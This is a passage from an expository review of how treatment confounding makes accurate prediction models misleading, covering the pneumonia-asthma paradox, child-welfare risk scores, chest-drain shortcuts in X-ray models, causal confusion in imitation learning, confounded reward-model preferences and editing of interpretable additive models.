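Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, reach a similar conclusion by defining harm directly. They call a model harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They analyze a simple case with one yes-or-no variable, in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. For an outcome such as death, taking treatment away harms a group exactly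 when the treatment lowered the group's risk. This condition doesn't include the model's accuracy on historical data. They conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee benefit, even when it holds up in external validation.

### When the records include treatment

If the records also list who went to intensive care, World A is easy to tell from World B. Of the 50 asthma patients who had ordinary care, an average of 12 or 13 die in World A and three in World B. The 950 who had intensive care are less informative because their death rates are close, at 5% in World A and 6% in World B.

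A test set with 30% of the records would contain only about 15 of the fifty patients, with around four deaths in World A and one in World B. If the hospital had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, there would be nobody to compare. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every kind of patient have some chance of getting the care in question.

How the developer uses the treatment data also matters. A developer might naturally test the model only on patients who had ordinary care, since their outcomes show what ordinary care does. In World A, the fitted model then has a Brier score of 0.1064, while a model with the correct risks of 25% and 12% scores 0.1061. The correct model's score is better, but the difference is too small to notice because only 50 of the 8,150 patients on ordinary care have asthma.

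Each of those 50 counts as 20 asthma patients, since only one in 20 had ordinary care. Weighting the patients this way makes the group resemble the whole hospital again, and the scores become 0.1175 and 0.1138. Coston and colleagues warn about unweighted tests for the same reason. In child welfare, call workers are more likely to investigate when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse, so a test on uninvestigated calls mostly measures performance on families with little such history.

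The weights work because, in the invented hospital, the choice of patients within each group was unrelated to their chances. A further world shows what happens when it isn't:

- **World C.** Intensive care does nothing, as in World B. But doctors can tell which patients are likely to survive, from impressions that they never write down, and they send those patients to intensive care. Among people with asthma, they send 950 who have a 5% risk and leave 50 who have a 25% risk. Among the others, they send 900 who have a 4% risk and leave 8,100 who have a 12% risk.

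The doctors' unwritten impression is an unmeasured confounder. For the asthma patients, the three worlds compare as follows:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Risk among those in intensive care | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Risk among those on ordinary care | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Deaths if all 1,000 get ordinary care | 250 | 60 | 60 |

Worlds A and C now have identical records, including treatment. No score computed from the records can tell them apart, for the same reason as with the previous pair of worlds. One can also build a version of World C with the same records in which doctors only tend to follow their impressions.

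Real confounding could also run in the opposite direction. Doctors are more likely to send the sickest patients to intensive care, so the 50 left on ordinary care would be healthier than average, and the true risk of sending everyone home would be above 25%.

So a test that uses treatment data requires the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. Liu and colleagues describe this as treating past decisions as if they were randomised. Schulam and Saria state a version of the assumption for their method and add that no statistical test can check it.

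The assumption may still be true. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable for child welfare calls, because their data include most of the information that call workers use. Their argument is about how the decisions were made, so the model's score can't support it, though someone who knows the work could dispute it.

The assumption is harder to defend when the decision-maker meets the person. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) discusses scores that help decide who gets housing. Caseworkers learn things in conversation that they never log, such as how resilient someone seems or whether they have friends to turn to. The correct weight for each unhoused person depends on those facts, so nobody can estimate it from the records. According to Edmonds and colleagues, standard methods then give too little priority to the people caseworkers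 had helped because of these unrecorded circumstances.

Without any assumption about how patients were chosen for intensive care, the records say very little about the effect of sending asthma patients home. In the invented hospital, nobody knows what would have happened to the 950 asthma patients in intensive care if they had stayed on ordinary care. They could all have lived or all have died, so sending everyone with asthma home could mean anything from 47.5 fewer deaths to 902.5 more.

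In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) develop intervals of this kind for comparing a new decision policy with an existing one. Their method narrows these intervals by ignoring uncertainty about cases that affect both policies equally. They acknowledge that further narrowing often requires untestable assumptions about the unmeasured confounders.

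### Seeing and doing

The worlds above are examples of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a system by a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and outside influences. An observer sees the values the equations produce. Intervening means replacing one of the equations with a fixed value, for example by giving every patient a drug regardless of what the doctors would have chosen.

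The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. Questions about seeing are about what tends to go with what, questions about doing are about what would happen after an intervention, and questions about imagining are about what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. Supervised learning answers questions about seeing, but what would happen to patients if they were sent home is a question about doing.

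Their causal hierarchy theorem establishes that answers of one kind almost never settle all the questions of the next kind. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of being an exception. Answers about seeing never settle all the questions about doing, because for every causal model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

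If the variables in the original model depend on each other, the proof constructs the other model by replacing all their causes with a single hidden cause that sets every variable at once. The hidden cause can produce the same pattern of observations, but changing one variable directly does not affect the others. World C is built in much the same way, with the doctors' unwritten impressions as the hidden cause.

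Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which a treatment can affect recovery even though the two are unrelated in the records. They compare two models. In the first, separate coin flips decide who gets treated and who recovers, so treatment has no effect. In the second, treatment would cure an extra quarter of the patients, but none of that quarter receives it under existing practice. Both models produce the same records, with half of the treated and half of the untreated recovering. If everyone were treated, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

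Another of their examples resembles the asthma reversal. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, but the records don't show who they are. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of the people who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

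The same limit applies to systems that learn to act from logs of earlier behaviour. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that takes a sequence of actions. In the example, two environments generate the same logged data but respond differently when the agent intervenes.

The theorem establishes that observations never determine the effects of all interventions, but it leaves open whether they determine the effect of a particular one. The comparison of Worlds A and C is more specific because it concerns the decision the hospital has to make. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that causal inference is still possible, but the data must be combined with assumptions about how the system works.

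Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that the same gap between seeing and doing exists, and they too note that strong enough assumptions can close it. Expert knowledge sometimes justifies those assumptions. In the hospital example, a doctor who knows how colleagues choose patients for intensive care might be able to rule out World C.

### When a test can give warning

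So far, the test set and the training data have come from hospitals with the same treatment policy. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients but gives intensive care to only half of those with asthma. In World A, 15% of its asthma patients die. The model predicts 6%, so the test shows that something is wrong, even if the records don't mention treatment. In World B, 6% would still die, as the model predicts.

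If a hospital gives intensive care to a share p of its asthma patients, the gap between their observed and predicted risk is (0.95 − p) × 20 percentage points. At a hospital that treats 90% of them intensively, the observed risk is 7%, one point above the predicted risk. With 1,000 asthma patients, a difference that small could easily be chance. Test data from a second hospital that follows the same guidelines may therefore show no sign of the problem, and the same applies to data from another year or to test sets that researchers have deliberately shifted in experiments.

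A warning doesn't identify its cause. The second hospital might treat its asthma patients less intensively, or it might just have sicker ones. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, show that this ambiguity can be impossible to resolve from the records. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model to flag patients who may have sepsis. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at one hospital and 77.3% at the other. Two explanations fit equally well:

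- **Different patients.** Sepsis is more common at the hospital with more deaths, affecting 70% of patients instead of 30%. The flag is wrong for 10% of patients at both hospitals, so a flagged patient is more likely to really have sepsis where sepsis is common. Patients in the same condition do equally well at both.
- **Different care.** The flag is always right, and patients in the same condition do worse at the hospital with more deaths.

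Both explanations produce the same records. Moving a patient with sepsis from one hospital to the other wouldn't change their risk of death under the first explanation, but under the second, moving them to the hospital with more deaths would raise it by 9.6 percentage points. About 340 flagged patients at each hospital would give a good chance of detecting the gap, but we couldn't tell which explanation is right however many patients we included.

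Outside knowledge can help here too. Shahin and colleagues calculate that "different patients" can explain the whole gap only if the flag is wrong for at least about 6% of patients, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally common and occur at the same rate in both hospitals. Clinicians who know that the flag is more accurate than that can reject this explanation.

A model can also pass a test at the second hospital and be dangerous there. Suppose the hospital gives intensive care to half of its asthma patients, but their asthma is milder, with a 10% risk of death under ordinary care and 2% under intensive care. The observed risk is then 6%, which matches the model's prediction. Yet sending 1,000 of these patients home would raise the number of deaths from 60 to 100. The lower rate of intensive care and the milder asthma would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but the model can pass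 as long as the remaining gap is small enough to look like chance.

Shahin and colleagues prove that agreement between hospitals cannot establish that patients in the same condition would do equally well at each. They also identify measurements that could settle this, such as a test that is given to every patient by the same method at every hospital and fully captures the part of their condition that affects the outcome. For a condition that is simply present or absent, two imperfect tests can be enough if their errors are independent and the condition is more common at some hospitals than at others.

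## Controlled experiments on models trained with confounded data

Researchers can simulate both of a person's potential outcomes and hide one from the model, whereas real records never contain both. Coston and colleagues used such a simulation to check whether an ordinary held-out test would lead to choosing the right model, then repeated the comparison on real child-welfare records.

### Simulated cases and child-welfare calls

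The simulation had 100,000 cases, divided into two groups. Treatment cut everyone's risk of a bad outcome by 90%, and riskier cases were more likely to be treated. Treatment was also more common in one group (71%) than in the other (40%). Without any treatment, 40% of all cases would have had the bad outcome, compared with 17% in the simulated records.

In the group with less treatment, a case's chance of getting treatment equalled its risk without treatment. A case with a 90% risk without treatment therefore had a 90% chance of treatment, and its observed risk was about 17%. A case with a 20% risk had an observed risk of about 16%, so the two cases look almost the same in the records.

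Coston and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to all the cases to estimate the observed risk, and another to only the untreated cases to estimate the risk without treatment. The observed-risk model looked better when they scored both on the recorded outcomes, but the untreated-risk model was better on the simulated outcomes without treatment. Scoring them on the untreated cases alone was also misleading. With a weaker treatment that only halved the risk, the two models ranked cases almost equally well, but the observed-risk model was still worse calibrated.

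Coston and colleagues tried to fix the observed-risk model by adding treatment to its inputs, but it still badly underestimated the untreated risk of cases that had received treatment. This is probably because the model used each case's actual treatment, so for treated cases it estimated the risk with treatment.

The simulation favoured the untreated-risk model because everything that influenced who got treatment was recorded and logistic regression was the right kind of formula. It therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary test leads people to choose the wrong model in practice.

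The real data came from more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 variables for each call. The treatment was an investigation, and the outcome was another report within six months. Coston and colleagues compared the same two kinds of model, this time using random forests, and the result again depended on the test:

| Outcomes used in the test | Model that looked better |
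|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Observed-risk model |
| Recorded outcomes of uninvestigated calls | Neither |
| Estimated outcomes of all calls without an investigation | Untreated-risk model |

The last test used doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of who gets treatment with a model of outcomes. The choice of test also affected conclusions about fairness. When tested on recorded outcomes, the untreated-risk model seemed poorly calibrated by race, because the county was more likely to investigate Black families and investigations lowered their recorded risk. In the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

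The true outcomes without an investigation are unknown, so Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, workers may offer services or, in the most serious cases, place a child outside the home. A good risk model should give these families high scores. The observed-risk model instead gave more high scores to calls that workers had decided not to investigate. Its AUC for predicting placement was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.62 for the untreated-risk model. If the county investigated only the half of calls with the highest scores, it would miss nearly half of the cases that ended in placement using the observed-risk model and 27% using the untreated-risk model.

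One weakness of this check is that the same agency decides placement, so a model that predicts placement well is matching the judgments of social workers, which may be wrong about some families. The doubly robust test also assumes, like the untreated-risk model, that the records contain every important reason for investigating. But the two kinds of evidence agree with each other and with the simulation, where the truth was known.

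### Traces of treatment in the inputs

A model can also pick up the effects of treatment from inputs recorded after treatment began. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, tested for this using MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They trained a model to predict which patients with sepsis would die within 28 days. Its inputs were the last measurements from the first 24 hours, by which time patients had received fluids through a drip.

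The model did well on held-out patients with the same kind of measurements, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 10 points when Doutreligne and colleagues tested it on measurements taken before the fluids. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. The area summarises both across all thresholds.

The drop seems to come mostly from the first model's reliance on later measurements. A model trained on early measurements performed competitively, so any lack of information in them probably explains little of the drop.

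A random split puts different patients in the test set but leaves the timing of their measurements unchanged. Doutreligne and colleagues used only measurements taken before the decision whether to give fluids, since a doctor has only those when deciding. But they still scored the model on deaths under the care that patients went on to receive. A model that had learned the asthma rule could pass this test, because asthma is in a patient's history long before any treatment for pneumonia.

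When air leaks around a lung and makes it collapse, doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

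The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without. The model therefore did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model found patients whom doctors had already treated.

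Collapsed lungs without drains might just be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a later study, gives more direct evidence that models use the drain itself. It reports that model confidence was higher for images with drains in two datasets, including images without a collapsed lung.

A labelled subgroup test exposes this fault because the correct answer doesn't depend on treatment. When the X-ray is taken, the lung has either collapsed or not, whether or not the patient has a chest drain. The untreated cases are already correctly labelled in the test set, so they only need to be separated from the others. The same test fails for asthma because labels can't show how many patients would have died without intensive care.

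Even for drains, someone has to think of the right subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate the search by grouping images that the model represented in similar ways. In the group with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. That difference would be a useful clue for a human reviewer. But on a set of bone and joint X-rays, the method barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard approach of splitting test results by recorded categories also misses differences that nobody recorded.

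### Copying recorded actions

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Developers can test the model by measuring how well it predicts the expert's next action in held-out recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why a good score on this test can be misleading. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. It will predict braking well in recordings of a human driver, but when the model drives, the light stays off until the model itself brakes, so it never brakes.

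"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares models trained to imitate an expert in simple control tasks and video games, including Pong. In one version of each task, the model could also see the expert's previous action, which was usually a good guide to the next one. Models trained on either version had almost no error on held-out recordings, and in Pong the model with the extra information had the lower loss but scored fewer points when it played. Across the tasks, models with the extra information needed many more recordings to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

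de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. One model saw the car's recent path and the other did not. The first predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). On the road it travelled little more than half as far, with 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

This error differs from the asthma reversal because no treatment has made a danger look safe. In both cases, though, the held-out data were recorded while the expert was making the decisions. The brake-light error is much easier to expose, because developers can let the model drive in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected situations. Both methods collect evidence that is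 not in the recordings.

Newer work has produced more remedies for particular cases. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a simulated two-armed robot whose training scenes contained six irrelevant cubes that never changed colour or position. A method designed to ignore such distractions succeeded in 82% to 96% of attempts across the test conditions. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that the problem remains unsolved in general. Each known case has needed its own fix, or expensive repeated questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. In the robot controller that paper describes, the model can reproduce part of the training target exactly by copying an input, a shortcut that "no amount of data removes".

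Researchers disagree about what to call these failures. Some attribute them to covariate shift, in which the model's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings. This explanation is compatible with confounding, because a misleading clue causes failures when the situations change.

### Confounded human preferences

Chatbot developers often ask people to choose between two answers, then train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model scores the chatbot's new answers during further training, so its mistakes can change how the chatbot behaves. A 2022 survey, *Causal Machine Learning*, describes early evidence of this kind of mistake from robotics, where reward models across three tasks picked up misleading clues even when they had many comparisons to learn from.

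Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that chatbot data can be confounded because the people who judge the answers often write the questions too. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask about specialised topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. Their expertise affects both the answers they see and the ones they choose, so the data don't show how other users would judge the same answers.

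To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a well-known dataset with two kinds of judges. Some wrote ordinary requests and judged how helpful the answers were. Others wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. Other researchers had already added synthetic judgements of each pair of answers by the other standard. With both judgements available for each pair, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how often the type of prompt matched the judge's goal in the training data.

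When the type of judge always matched the type of prompt in the training data, the reward models were accurate on new matching examples. On mismatched examples, such as a helpfulness judge with a provocative prompt, their accuracy was just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary held-out set from fully matched data would contain no mismatched examples, so it could not reveal this failure. Adding some mismatched examples to the training data helped, as did a design that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a clue. But when the training data contained no mismatched examples, none of the three designs tested did well on them.

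In another experiment, they defined the better answer by a formula that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. The reward model saw only the texts and which answer was better. They varied how closely the two qualities went together in training, then tested the model on data with the same correlation and on data where the correlation was negative:

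| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test score falls by less than two points as the correlation rises, while the score on the changed data falls by almost seven. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would face. The two scores differ by 4.8 points even with no correlation in training, so confounding can't explain the whole gap. The changed test is probably harder anyway, because the overall scores are closer together when an answer is strong on one quality and weak on the other.

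The first experiment was also easier than real life, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the reward models each judge's goal, which real preference data seldom include.

### Health-record models and drug effects

Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, when a patient's pressure is falling. High doses therefore coincide with low pressure in the records, and a model can learn that the drugs lower blood pressure. Researchers know the true direction of the effect from pharmacology, so they can check what the model has learned even without a simulation.

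Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, tested models that forecast nine vital signs from intensive care records. They compared each model with a forecast that nothing will change. On patients like those in training, a transformer called PatchTST had an average error of 8.93, against 10.57 for the no-change forecast. It also beat the no-change forecast when the test patients differed in age from the training patients. But when the two groups differed in how much vasopressor they received, PatchTST's error was 12.15, worse than the no-change forecast's 10.83.

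That test alone doesn't isolate the drug's effect, since patients on high doses are also sicker. So Xu and colleagues took the same patients and set their doses to zero in the input. For PatchTST and two similar models, the forecast moved in the direction that pharmacology predicts only 36% to 41% of the time. One of the two was Chronos-2, which its developers had pretrained on other data. The Causal Transformer, a model designed to estimate treatment effects, got the direction right 63% of the time.

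Xu and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Park and colleagues trained 81 transformers on records of patients with sepsis. Replacing the real doses with zeros, or shuffling them between patients, left the prediction error almost unchanged. The models had learned very little about what the drugs do, and their accuracy didn't depend on it. A model can therefore have low held-out error even if it has failed to learn a drug's effect or has learned it in reverse.

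To correct the directions, Xu and colleagues gave their own model 70 rules from pharmacology, each stating whether a drug raises or lowers a vital sign. The model then got the direction right 86% of the time, and its error when vasopressor use changed was 9.42. When they instead inferred the rules from the training records, only 48% of the directions matched pharmacology, no better than chance, and the benefit disappeared. The rules correct only the direction of each effect, but a doctor choosing a dose also needs the size, which the model still learns from confounded records.

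Larger models predict recorded outcomes better. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares models with 160 million and 2.4 billion parameters on American patients. The larger model had a higher AUC for breast cancer (0.933 versus 0.918) and for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks (0.950 versus 0.936). In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), the gains levelled off beyond 28 million parameters because there was too little training data. Better predictions of recorded outcomes are not evidence that scale removes confounding. To test that directly, researchers could train models of different sizes on the same records and compare their predicted drug effects with known ones, as Xu and colleagues did for models of different designs.

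Adding more variables does not by itself remove confounding. The observed-risk model in Allegheny County had over 1,000 variables and still underestimated the risk for families that investigations had helped. Extra variables are useful if they record why people got treatment and the developer adjusts for those reasons. Doctors' notes and scans may contain some of those reasons, but *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) warns that a model's compressed version of such data can leave them out. It proposes having experts mark the relevant information during training.

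### Do causal variables predict better in new places?

Hiding the dashboard made the imaginary driving model safer, which suggests using only variables that cause the outcome as a general remedy. Causes should still predict the outcome when circumstances change, while other variables may not. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models in one setting, such as one group of states, and tested them in another.

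Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the available variables were more accurate every time than models restricted to causal variables, in both the original and the new setting. Their accuracy also fell no more between settings. Algorithms that search for causal variables did no better than the researchers' own choices, and the findings held up when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in those choices.

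In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden confounders differ between settings, and that variables which don't cause the outcome can improve predictions by serving as proxies for those confounders. In their simulation, the outcome rose with a variable in every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that it fell. Several methods designed to find relationships that hold in every setting also got the direction wrong. Adding summary information about each setting corrected the direction, and adding a variable related to the hidden confounder improved predictions further.

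*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) questions Nastl and Hardt's choice of causal variables. Several of these variables had an unstable relationship with the outcome, while some that they had not classed as causal had a stable one. On this view, the experiments show that the usual assumptions about causal variables fail in these datasets, not that causal knowledge is useless.

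Some newer results favour causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to build new variables from existing ones. When researchers altered the inputs but left the underlying mechanism alone, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the best competing systems. It also kept 91% to 95% of its performance when tested in other American states or a later year. This doesn't directly contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the system uses causal information as a guide without discarding everything else. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy for a model that uses only causal variables, trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if the direct influences on the outcome stay the same, and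 a change in unrecorded treatment would violate that condition.

Another option is to train on data from many places, but the gains so far are partial. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that combined models from five American healthcare databases, holding out one database at a time for testing. The combined models were better at ranking patients in the unseen database, but their predicted risks were still poorly calibrated there.

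All of these studies measure how well a model predicts recorded outcomes in a new place, not whether its predictions are safe to act on. A model restricted to causal variables could still learn the asthma rule, because asthma affects both the illness and the care patients get, and so would count as a cause of death from pneumonia.

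## Reading the learned model: what inspection finds and misses

The Pittsburgh team noticed the asthma rule by reading it, not from any test score. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained another kind of readable model on data from the same patients, and it was as accurate as unreadable ones.

### An additive model of pneumonia deaths

The model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. Each variable has a curve that converts a patient's value into points, and the model adds the points up. A few extra terms depend on two variables at once:

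log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. β₀ sets the baseline, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of variables. Logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms and where every fⱼ is a straight line.

All the curves start flat. The training algorithm takes one variable, fits a very small decision tree that slightly reduces the remaining prediction errors, and adds the tree's output to that variable's curve. It then does the same for each of the other variables and repeats the cycle many times. A sum of small trees can take any shape, including sudden steps. After these passes, the algorithm freezes the curves and searches for pairs of variables that together explain some of the remaining errors.

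Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. One pair was age and cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest. The researchers refitted the model on 100 resampled versions of the training data and drew error bars from the variation between fits.

The model converts a total score s into a probability using 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 40 contributes −0.27, so a 40-year-old who is average in every other way has a score of −2.47 and a risk of 7.8%. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, or 0.22 points. With asthma, the 40-year-old's risk would be about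 6.4%.

On the 4,352 test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for a method based on boosting. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy here. Much of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from using exact measurements. The logistic regression used ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

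Besides the asthma pattern, the new model had learned similar ones that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with chest pain and 18% lower with lung disease. The chest pain effect was the largest of the three, yet nobody had noticed it. Caruana later added heart disease and said that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too.

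Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with chest pain or lung disease also got earlier and more aggressive care, but the dataset can't confirm this, just as it can't for asthma.

Some curves showed how hospitals had kept the records. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database stored every rate in that range as zero, as it did with other normal findings.

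### Repairing a curve

An editor can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The training procedure shifts every term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits on screen. With a physician's advice, they set the asthma term to zero in a model of the Pittsburgh data. They call the edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

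In the invented hospital from the theory section, with asthma as the model's only variable, setting its term to zero would raise the predicted risk of death for asthma patients from 6% to the hospital's average of about 11%, still well below their 25% risk under ordinary care. Redrawing the term to give 25% would be correct, but nobody could tell from records of asthma and death alone whether to choose 25% or 15%. The number has to come from expert judgement, and the original curve will still score better on a held-out test.

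Age needed a similar judgement because the pneumonia model's predicted risk dropped sharply after 100. The drop could be an accident of having so few patients that old, or people who live that long may be unusually hardy. Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for this group because the physicians feared that very old patients would otherwise miss out on care. The edit lowered accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected just 28 patients in a sample of 5,000, so the small change doesn't show that the new curve is right.

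Edits can also reflect a preference between kinds of error. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis. A physician raised its scores for very low blood pressure because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors. They would edit a prostate cancer model differently, since false alarms do more harm there. A curve redrawn for this reason may lead to better decisions, but its output is no longer simply an estimate of risk.

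People also disagree about what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan and gives lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five thought the lower scores made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask finance experts. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

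Deleting asthma from the data before training works much less well than setting its term to zero, and it leaves no asthma curve for a doctor to question. Suppose that in the invented hospital 80% of patients with asthma wheeze, compared with 5% of the others, and that wheezing has no effect of its own on treatment or death. A model trained on wheezing but not asthma will learn a risk of 7.9% for patients who wheeze and 11.1% for those who don't. Much of the asthma pattern remains, and it now also lowers the predicted risk of 450 wheezing patients who don't have asthma.

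If both variables stay in the data, the asthma curve carries the whole effect and the wheezing curve is flat, so an editor can remove the effect by changing one term. For this reason, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) advises developers to keep suspect variables during training and edit the model afterwards. But when variables overlap in real data, training can spread one effect across several curves, and setting one of them to zero removes only part of the effect. Caruana acknowledges that additive models don't solve the problem of correlated variables.

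### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues used odd-looking curves to search for the effects of treatment. A patient's underlying risk should change smoothly as a blood measurement rises, but doctors often start treatment at a round-number threshold. If every patient above the threshold gets an effective treatment, the observed risk drops suddenly there. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the observed risk rises to a peak and then declines.

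Their program checks each step in each curve by comparing how well a sudden step and a gradual slope fit the recorded outcomes. It also looks for places where a rising risk starts to fall. The type of model affects what this search can find. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that additive models built from trees picked up a jump in the blood-pressure curve that other additive models missed, which is a reason to distrust a smooth curve.

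The researchers applied the method to the Pittsburgh pneumonia data and to three releases of the MIMIC intensive care database, which together cover three decades. Two of the clearest examples in the MIMIC data were creatinine and sodium:

- **Creatinine.** This waste product builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so higher levels should be more dangerous. In the newest release, with 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.
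- **Sodium.** In all three releases, the risk began to fall at about 150 mEq/L, although higher levels indicate a more severe disorder. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the levels where the risk fell.

Lengerich and colleagues warn that any accurate model trained on these records will learn that severely raised sodium is safer than moderately raised sodium. If hospitals used such a model to allocate care, they could divert treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

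This is stronger evidence than the asthma rule, because the newest MIMIC release records treatments, and treatment use changes at about the same levels as the risk. But this doesn't prove that treatment caused the drop. For example, some patients with very high creatinine have lived with kidney failure for years on regular dialysis, and may be more stable than people whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that firmly establishing causation would require prospective studies, and that some apparent jumps may come from sparse data.

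The curves also changed as care changed. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 faded over the three releases, while the fall in risk at high creatinine became stronger between the last two. Doctors may therefore need to inspect a model again after it is retrained on newer records.

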